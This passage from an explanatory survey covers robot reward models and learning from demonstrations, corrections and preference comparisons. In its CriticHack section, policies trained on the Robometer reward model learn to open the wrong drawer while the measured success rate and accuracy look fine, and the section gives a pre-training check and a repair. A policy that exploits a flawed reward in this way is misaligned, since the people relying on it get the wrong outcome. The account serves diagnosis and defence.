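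Wu and colleagues used these rewards to try to improve a policy that had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 55.6 per cent of simulated attempts. The success rate rose to 58.9 per cent with the progress model and to 60.7 per cent with the simulator's own reward. It was 55.3 per cent with the summed scores of all three models and 53.4 per cent with RoboReward. These differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy for each reward. Results also varied by one to three points between repeated evaluations.

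The progress model was more useful for choosing training data. For each of four real tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts, scored them with it, and had the robot imitate the better ones. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 47 to 62 per cent for opening a drawer and from 8 to 88 per cent for pulling a tissue out of a box. With scores from the original vision-language model, success was even higher on the tissue task, at 95 per cent, but fell to 18 per cent on the drawer task.

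*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), another model from March 2026, learns from real failures as well. Its dataset has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Nobody had scored the failures, and the progress made in a failed attempt is hard to score. But a failed attempt is worse than a successful one at the same task, so Robometer learns to predict which of two videos is better. It also learns to estimate progress and the probability of success. Its training also includes successful videos that run partly backwards and videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress is zero.

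In a test on 100 recordings from a real arm, Robometer detected failures better than the alternatives. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer to train a real arm, success on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward it reached 55 per cent. They traced the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt early.

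### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer has the same weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, October 2026) trained policies on it and recorded what they learned to do. People commonly trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the robot's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both tests, but the robot learned to open the wrong drawer.

The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues sorted every simulated attempt into one of three outcomes, using the true positions of the drawers, which Robometer did not receive:

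- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-drawer failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** anything else, usually an attempt that achieves little.

One experiment started from a policy trained only on demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 88 times, opened the wrong drawer 72 times and failed in another way 352 times. Copies of this policy then trained for 5,040 attempts each. Five copies received Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as their reward, based on eight frames of each attempt. Another five received the true completion, measured as how far the middle drawer was open as a share of 54 mm.

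With Robometer's scores as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. With true completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which could be chance. Only the reward differed, so Robometer's scores caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. The increase appeared in all five Robometer copies and in three more when the experiment was repeated.

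To see whether this would happen outside the simulator, Luo and colleagues put the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a real arm, without further training, and ran 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Reward in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
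| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after training on Robometer than after training on true completion, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 points. Success rates differed too little to mean much.

The problem affects more than one reward model. Training with rewards from RoboReward's larger model raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. Luo and colleagues also tried the method that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the stopping rule accepted 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of the successes.

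### Why the accuracy check missed it

Luo and colleagues measured how well Robometer separates outcomes with a number called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the starting policy's attempts, it was 0.850, which looks good. But against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin flip, and against other failures it was 0.914. The overall figure is an average weighted by how many failures there are of each kind. Since 83 per cent of the failures were of the other kind, it comes to

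0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer takes account of which drawer an instruction names by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to almost zero. But when it named the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the upper one (0.60). So Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but hardly distinguishes one drawer from another. Its training included wrong instructions, but mostly for quite different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos of the same action on another object in the same scene.

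### The reweighting rule

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common during training, although Robometer scored successes slightly higher, at 0.64 against 0.61 on average. To explain this, Luo and colleagues use a known result about training that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the starting policy. Under the best policy for that objective, the probability of each attempt is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score / β), rescaled so that all probabilities add up to 1. A high value of β, called the temperature, keeps the policy close to where it started, while a low one lets it shift further towards high-scoring attempts.

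The effect is easy to follow with the drawer policy's starting shares and three invented scores. Suppose every success scores 0.8, every wrong-drawer failure 0.75 and every other failure 0.2, with a temperature of 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share × exp | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.852 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.632 | 25% |
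| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 41% |

The products add up to 2.509, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The success rate doubles, but wrong-drawer failures also grow from 14 to 25 per cent, because both replace other kinds of failure. At high temperatures, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average over all attempts, here 0.38, even if it scores lower than success.

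If the scores for success and wrong-drawer failure were swapped, the start of training would look much the same. At a temperature of 0.5, success would still grow to 31 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 28 per cent. But at a temperature of 0.02, success would fall to 9 per cent and wrong-drawer failures would make up the other 91 per cent. Something similar happened in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steer the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

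The rule only reweights behaviour the policy already shows, while ordinary training can also produce new behaviour. Still, Luo and colleagues applied the rule to the starting policy's real scores, choosing the temperature to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured increases, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2.

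### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so it can be tested before any training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second simulated task, in which the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, lies nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour. Stacking the wrong cube therefore takes the place of stacking the right one, and the scores for these two outcomes have to be compared with each other instead of with the average.

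Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if a decoy of nearly the same red lay in the favoured position, but not if the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase in a third arrangement, where training alternated between a near-red and a blue decoy.

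All three predictions held. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in the arrangement where the researchers had predicted an increase. In the other two arrangements, wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero, and success rose to 88 and 84 per cent. If the researchers had tested only the second arrangement, Robometer would have appeared to judge attempts very accurately.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check to run before training. Someone runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. On a real robot, a person can label the outcomes from video. The check was right in all nine cases Luo and colleagues tried, though they made two of the predictions only after training.

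### Putting the other objects back

The rule also suggests repairing the score by removing whatever the robot earns for moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the recorded states, put every unnamed object back where it had started, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the arm had opened the upper drawer by mistake, these frames showed the arm next to a drawer that hadn't moved. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61.

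Policies trained on the edited frames did about as well as those trained on true completion. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. On the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent, and no wrong stacks remained. On the real arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for those trained on the original frames. When Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without moving anything back, the wrong-object failures returned, so the repair works because things are moved back.

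They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The rule failed badly on the drawer task, where 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Training with it cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The study covers two short simulated tasks and one task on a real arm, with all training in simulation. The repair needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it can't directly help a robot that learns in a real kitchen. Luo and colleagues trained only single-task policies, not general ones that follow many instructions. They suggested training videos that show the same action on a different object, but didn't test whether these would correct the reward models themselves. Their check only looks for a failure that someone has already thought to label.

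The repair could also hide damage. Even with true completion as the reward, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 5 points, mostly because more of the successful attempts opened both drawers. With the edited frames it rose by 4.7 points, so the repair didn't discourage this either. An instruction to put the mug on the mark doesn't include the laptop, so if the arm pushed the laptop off the desk, the reward model would score frames that showed the laptop back in its place.

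## Learning from demonstrations and corrections

The owner of the mug might never mention the laptop but would still steer around it. If the owner takes hold of the robot's arm and guides the mug along path B, the recording includes the detour missing from the instruction. A robot can copy the recorded movements, or it can infer what the owner wanted and plan its own movements.

### Copying the movements

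Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each recorded step as a training example. The input is the state *s*, and the correct output is the action *a* that the person took there. Training makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the policy π by maximising the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all recorded steps.

Engineers need neither a reward nor a success detector when the recorded actions are the ground truth. But training doesn't account for the consequences of errors, so a movement that is 1 cm off counts about the same over an empty part of a desk as next to an open laptop.

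Small errors also compound. Suppose the trained arm chooses ten movements a second, so path B takes 60 steps, and it makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 while it stays in familiar states. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would average 0.6 bad steps per delivery. But a mistake can move the mug somewhere the owner never took it, such as 5 cm closer to the laptop, and the recordings don't show what to do from there. In the worst case, the arm never recovers, so it goes wrong on 45 per cent of deliveries and averages 15 bad steps out of 60. On a path twice as long, it averages 51 bad steps out of 120. For small error rates, the number of bad steps in this worst case grows roughly with the square of the path's length.

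Engineers can reduce the problem by also recording how a person recovers from bad positions, or by letting a person take over when the arm drifts.

Vision-language-action models also have these weaknesses because engineers usually train them first on large collections of recordings of people steering robots. Many of them produce a short sequence of movements at a time, so an error has fewer chances to affect the next decision. That doesn't help a model that has learned the wrong reason for a movement. Before Xu and colleagues gave their arm further training, it often grasped the tape whatever the instruction was. A policy can match many recordings by reaching for the usual object and ignoring the instruction.

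### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the person's actions. The robot can then use that reward to plan in situations nobody demonstrated. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, a robot that copies path B may pass straight over it, while a robot that plans with a laptop penalty still goes around it.

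A demonstration always fits more than one reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every path equally good. Path B is also the best path for any laptop penalty above 2, so it fits a penalty of 3 as well as 4,000.

A single correction can also change several features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these changes could be what the person wanted.

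Some of the ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrations the person gives on one desk. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, so behaviour can't reveal whether a person's reward includes it. Behaviour also can't reveal the rewards in states that nobody can reach. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these hidden differences in reward start to matter when the robot moves to a world that responds differently to its actions.

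For example, the robot might infer a bonus for turning its shoulder to the left, because that moves the mug closer to the mark from where the arm is mounted, and an equal penalty for turning back. The two cancel out, so the arm behaves well. If the owner mounts the arm on the opposite side of the desk, the same turn moves the mug away from the mark but still earns the bonus.

### A demonstration as a choice

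To narrow down the possible rewards, the robot needs a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one that covers many kinds of human behaviour. It has three parts:

- *C* is the set of options the person could choose from. For a demonstration, these are all the trajectories the person could have shown.
- ψ, which they call the grounding, turns each option into a robot trajectory. A demonstration already is one, so ψ leaves it as it is.
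- β is the person's rationality, meaning how reliably the person picks the best option. As in inverse reward design, 0 stands for random choices.

The probability that a person with reward *r* chooses option *c* is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers every option c′ in *C*, and r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the whole trajectory. This is the Boltzmann formula, which Shah and colleagues also used to read people's wishes from the state of a room. Jeon and colleagues justify it with a model of someone who looks for an option that is good enough on average. Among all the ways such a person could choose, the formula describes the one that assumes the least beyond that.

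In the mug example, β = 1 and the owner could have demonstrated A, B or C. The robot knows the values of delivery and time, but not whether the laptop penalty is 0 or 20.

| Option | Return if the penalty is 0 | Chance of choosing it | Return if the penalty is 20 | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the laptop | 6 | 0.879 | −14 | almost 0 |
| B: round the laptop | 4 | 0.119 | 4 | 0.982 |
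| C: the arm never moves | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.018 |

The owner demonstrates B. If the robot started with even odds, Bayes' rule raises its belief in the penalty to 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.119), or 0.89.

The demonstration gives much less information about the size of the penalty. The chance of choosing B is 0.72 if the penalty is 3, 0.976 if it is 7, and 0.982 if it is 20 or 4,000. So the robot learns that the laptop probably matters, but not how long a detour is worth taking to avoid it. On the desk with the pile of books, the size of the penalty would determine which way the arm goes.

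### A push and the off switch

The same formula applies when the owner interrupts the arm instead of demonstrating. Suppose the arm sets off along path A and the owner pushes it aside. The push lasts only a moment, so the robot has to infer the whole trajectory the owner meant. In Jeon and colleagues' method, the robot keeps the start and end of its planned path fixed and bends the rest smoothly through the point it was pushed to. Here, that gives path B.

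The owner could push, which leads to path B, or do nothing, which leads to path A. Pushing takes effort, which subtracts 1 from the owner's reward. An owner who doesn't care about the laptop would push with probability e³ / (e³ + e⁶), or 0.047, while an owner with a penalty of 20 would almost certainly push. The probability the robot assigns to the penalty therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which is higher than after the demonstration because the push took effort.

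If the owner switches the arm off after one second, the mug stays where it is and the attempt is worth −1 for the second spent. With no penalty, the owner would give up a delivery worth 6, so the chance of pressing the switch is about 1 in 1,100. With a penalty of 20, pressing it is almost certain. Seeing the switch pressed therefore raises the robot's belief in the penalty to 0.999.

Jeon and colleagues show that people's instructions, their praise and punishment, and the reward functions they write can also count as choices of this kind. Treating a written reward function this way is close to inverse reward design. The robot combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each depends only on the person's reward. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence, since an owner who reaches for the off switch has decided not to push the robot instead.

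### Options the person didn't have

The 0.89 figure assumes the owner could have taken path A. Suppose a lamp over the laptop blocked that path during the demonstration and the robot didn't detect it. The owner could then choose only between B and C, and would pick B with probability 0.982 whatever the laptop penalty was. The demonstration gives no evidence about the penalty, so the robot's belief should stay at 0.5. But if the robot assumes path A was open, its belief still rises to 0.89.

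A wrong assumption about a missing reaction can be worse. If the robot takes path A and the owner does nothing, the formula lowers the probability the robot assigns to a penalty of 20 to almost zero. That is reasonable if the owner was watching and could have pushed the arm, but not if the owner was in the kitchen.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

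The researchers simulated people who demonstrated routes across 20-by-20 grids with lava, and robots that assumed the wrong set of possible routes. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a robot earned than it would have with the right set. The best route in the table is the best one in either the person's set or the robot's.

| Could the person take the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Average regret |
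|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's and more | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's and some others | 2.059 |

In every row, the median regret was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its behaviour. In the mug example, the arm goes around the laptop whenever it assigns a probability above 0.1 to a penalty of 20, so wrongly raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.89 doesn't change its path.

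The first two rows differ in which set is the person's and which is the robot's. If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is then zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in the worst case, and the robot can learn the opposite of the person's true preferences. In one example, both routes available to the person were long and crossed a lot of lava, so the person chose the slightly better one. The robot assumed the person could also have chosen several shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava.

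Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since that makes the last row less likely. But an extra option can also do harm. In the lamp example, the robot wrongly counted the route blocked by the lamp as an option. If the owner cares about the laptop, this mistake moves the robot towards the truth. If not, the blocked route was the best one, and the robot learns to avoid the laptop needlessly.

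The study used invented sets, mostly drawn at random, in small grids. Regret was 0.666 in one test with a more realistic cause, a person who considers only routes that end at the goal.

### How far to trust the person

Even with the right options, the robot needs a value for β, and many researchers use 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that β should depend on the kind of feedback, since steering a robot arm is harder than answering a question about two videos.

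They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the owner does have a penalty of 20 but slips while guiding the arm and demonstrates path A by accident:

| | Robot assumes β = 1 | Robot assumes β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the penalty after one demonstration of B | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Belief in the penalty after one accidental demonstration of A | almost 0 | 0.18 |
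| Demonstrations of B needed after the slip to get back above 0.5 | 9 | 4 |

The robot with the low β learns less from a good demonstration, but its estimate of the reward still moves in the right direction and can recover from a bad one. Ghosal and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among those that best fit the data, whatever β the robot assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises.

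The robot's response to the off switch is especially sensitive to β. One press moved its belief to 0.999 with β = 1, but would move it only to 0.70 with β = 0.1. The smaller change seems more sensible, because people also press the switch for other reasons, such as a ringing phone.

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward to aim for, then measured how well their feedback fitted it. In simulated grid worlds, robots that used the estimate did about as well as robots that knew the true β and, when the person's feedback was very noisy, much better than robots that assumed β = 1.

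Real people also make systematic mistakes, which the formula doesn't describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of them. Estimating β helped when the simulated people looked only at the near future or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, robots that had an exact model of the bias often did much better.

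In another test, seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they nearly always got right.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons later, to fine-tune the reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order isn't always best, because a very unreliable person gives more information through comparisons. Their way of measuring β requires telling people which reward to pursue, which would be hard with someone who, like the mug's owner, has never expressed their preferences as numbers.

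### When the robot lacks the feature

The robot in the mug example had the laptop among its candidate features. If a robot instead has no feature for what the person cares about, every explanation it considers is wrong, but a simple learner still picks one of them.

A common rule for learning from a push adds a share α of the change in each feature to that feature's weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path)

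Suppose the arm starts with weights of 10 for delivery, −1 for each second and 0 for the laptop, and α is 0.5. Pushing it from path A to path B adds 2 seconds and removes one pass over the laptop. The laptop's weight becomes −0.5, so the arm now avoids it. But the weight for time rises from −1 to 0, so the arm also learns that the owner is in no hurry. Without a laptop feature, the arm would learn only about time.

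*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect this problem. The robot estimates β together with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. If the person seems to be acting almost at random under every reward the robot can represent, the robot probably lacks a feature.

Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup down to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people had to avoid the laptop, the robot identified the right feature with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its estimate of β was low for every reward.

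When people started from a different position, the warning failed for some of them. Their paths away from their bodies also happened to lead away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Others chose paths without regard to the laptop, and their demonstrations produced a low β. With all 12 demonstrations together, the robot still slightly favoured the inference that people were protecting the laptop, but with low confidence.

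People can also demonstrate a feature that is in the robot's model in a way the model doesn't predict. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every moment, so the best demonstration would push the cup straight down and slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the feature clearly.

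Corrections require a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it moves. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push *u* with *u\**, the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. If someone twists the cup upright but the robot's model includes only height, the twist may still change the height a little. A much smaller push straight down would have changed it by the same amount, so β is low and the robot gives the twist little weight as evidence about height.

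In a study with another 12 people, the method clearly reduced errors when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, but made no significant difference when the robot had the feature. The robot only avoids learning something false, so a person who wants the cup upright still has to straighten it every time. The method also gets weaker as the robot's set of possible rewards grows, because a large set nearly always contains some reward that fits the correction.

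In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask a person to teach it a feature missing from its reward. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns from these movements to predict how strongly the feature applies in any state, and the robot adds the learned feature to its reward. This took less data than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations, and the resulting reward worked better in new situations.

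### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Guiding the arm away from the laptop still changes several things at once. Ngui and colleagues suggest that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. The robot's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so none of them can explain why the motion became acceptable.

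They tested this in simulation with a cup next to the laptop, where the arm had to avoid only the laptop. When trained on movements of the arm, none of their models learned which object to avoid, and all marked the area around both. When the training data showed the laptop moving while the cup stayed put, one model learned nearly the right feature. That model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the arm right.

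In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The training data contained movements with an open cup, and others with a closed cup, labelled as showing no preference. A different kind of model, which represents the scene as a network of objects, learned to ignore the laptop almost completely when the cup was closed. With a fixed safety rule, someone would have to write in that exception. But in the other tests, this kind of model tended to keep the arm too far from the laptop.

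Ngui and colleagues generated all the training movements themselves, without ordinary users. They plan to study when people prefer correcting the robot to correcting the scene. Some ambiguity remains, because moving a laptop also changes its distance from everything else on the desk.

### Indifferent or just not paying attention

Demonstrations can mislead even when the robot has all the right features. An owner who concentrates on keeping a full mug level may pass 5 cm from the laptop on one run and 40 cm from it on the next. The robot can't tell whether the owner doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't thinking about it.

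Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this by giving each feature its own β:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Here φ₁(τ) is the total of the first feature along the trajectory τ, θ₁ is its weight in the person's reward, and β₁ is how much attention the person paid to it. Only the product of attention and weight affects behaviour. If the owner paid no attention to the laptop, the demonstrations are equally likely whether its weight is 0 or −20.

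Their robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. It judges this by comparison with simulated demonstrations in which somebody did or didn't care about the feature. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it assumes the person paid close attention to that feature in the new ones and little attention to it in the old ones.

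In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. Before each one, the researchers reminded them of all four aims, which were keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, and avoiding the laptop and people. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The differences are small but statistically significant. The robot in this study always named the right feature, but a robot that has to guess the feature from the variation won't always get it right.

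### Adding words to a demonstration

The owner can say what matters while demonstrating, instead of waiting for the robot to ask. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with language on a task much like the mug example, in which an arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person.

The robot's state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations in the scene. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the 19 numbers matter for it. This list is the mask. Training then fits the reward to the demonstrations and adds a second term:

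penalty = sum over the unmarked numbers of |r(state with that number changed) − r(state)|

The training program randomly shifts the person's position and penalizes the reward model if the reward changes, so the reward model learns to ignore that number. Deleting the unmarked numbers would be easier, but the reward model would then completely lose any number that the language model wrongly left out.

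Hwang and colleagues simulated people with up to five preferences about distances and the angle of the mug. They scored each learned reward by how often it picked the better of two trajectories. A model that received the instruction as an extra input, without the mask, needed on average up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked well with perfect masks but badly with the language model's masks, especially when there were many demonstrations.

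Instructions can be vague too. If the owner says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. Clarifying the instructions raised the masks' average F1 score from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for instructions that were clear from the start.

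For a test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The robot used its learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories, and the researchers measured how far its choice fell short of the best one. The shortfall was 44.8 per cent smaller with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59.4 per cent smaller with perfect masks.

The mask depends on the instruction mentioning everything that matters. In the simulations, each instruction described features of the person's true reward. If someone says "Stay close to the table" while steering around the laptop, the mask could leave out the laptop. Training would then teach the reward model to ignore the laptop, even though the demonstration went around it.

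### Demonstrating in more than one world

Some ambiguity about an expert's reward function remains however many demonstrations they give in one world. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations in two sufficiently different worlds can be enough to remove it, so Villin and colleagues ask which worlds a person should demonstrate in. This is useful when it is easy to change the world, for example by rearranging a desk, and the expert's time is limited.

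The robot first asks for demonstrations in each available world in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the world where a demonstration would most improve its estimate of the least certain parts of the reward. Villin and colleagues proved that the robot's worst shortfall across these worlds then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that this rate doesn't depend on the number of worlds.

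In one experiment, each method received 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert and was tested in 1,000 new worlds. The table gives the shortfall in the worst of these worlds, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The training worlds differed from each other either by similar amounts or by very uneven amounts.

| Method | Evenly different worlds | Unevenly different worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the reward, chooses worlds actively | 2.9 | 12.6 |
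| Infers the reward, takes worlds in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infers the reward from one world | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copies actions from one world | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When both methods trained on only one world, copying the expert's actions did better than inferring a reward. A reward inferred from one world can include a bonus like the one for turning the shoulder left, and planning with it elsewhere can be worse than repeating the old movements. The advantage of inferring a reward came from training on different worlds. An imitation method that trained on several worlds also did fairly well when they differed evenly, scoring 4.9, but did worse when they differed unevenly, scoring 24.5.

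The active method in the table skipped the first phase, in which the robot tries every world in turn. The proof requires this phase, but leaving it out gave better results. In a second test, with 100 mazes, the method without this phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as the robot learned from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated expert moved at random in them, and from this the robot could infer that all places other than the goals were equally good.

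A real person might stop in such a maze, but the method assumes an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Its guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this. The worlds were also small, with at most 49 states, and the rewards were weighted sums of known features.

Choosing worlds well also can't make up for a poor set to choose from. If a lamp blocks the space above the laptop on every desk where the owner can demonstrate, no demonstration will show whether the owner minds a mug passing over the laptop. When someone takes the lamp away, the robot has to rely on whatever it assumed before the first demonstration.

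## Learning from comparisons and ratings

Some behaviour, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In preference learning, people watch pairs of attempts and choose the one that looks more like the desired behaviour, and a computer fits a reward model to their choices. The robot then trains on that reward model, so nobody has to write a reward function or perform the task.

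### From choices to a reward model

Earlier researchers had learned from human comparisons on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Their training repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts according to its current policy, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings.
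2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the choices so far.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's predictions, which produces new behaviour to judge.

Step 3 needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula for two options, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

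P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂))

Here R̂₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum covers all judged pairs. If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose the two clips show paths A and B in full, and the reward model hasn't learned anything about the laptop. It scores A at 6 and B at 4, so it predicts that the owner will pick B with probability 0.119. If the owner picks B, the loss is −log 0.119, or 2.13. Learning a laptop penalty of 3 reduces the loss to 0.31, and a penalty of 7 reduces it to 0.007. Larger penalties barely reduce the loss further, so comparing A with B provides little information about how far above 7 the penalty should be.

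The choices also don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 3 to the reward for every second adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so the predicted choice stays the same. On the desk, such a constant would teach the arm to take longer. Christiano and colleagues gave all attempts the same length, which makes the constant harmless.

The researchers collected 700 human judgments for each of eight simulated robot tasks. The trained robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, although the researchers ran each task only once with human feedback. Most of the raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per judgment. For the backflip, the researchers gave 900 judgments themselves in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they also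 spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, which produced a less elegant flip.

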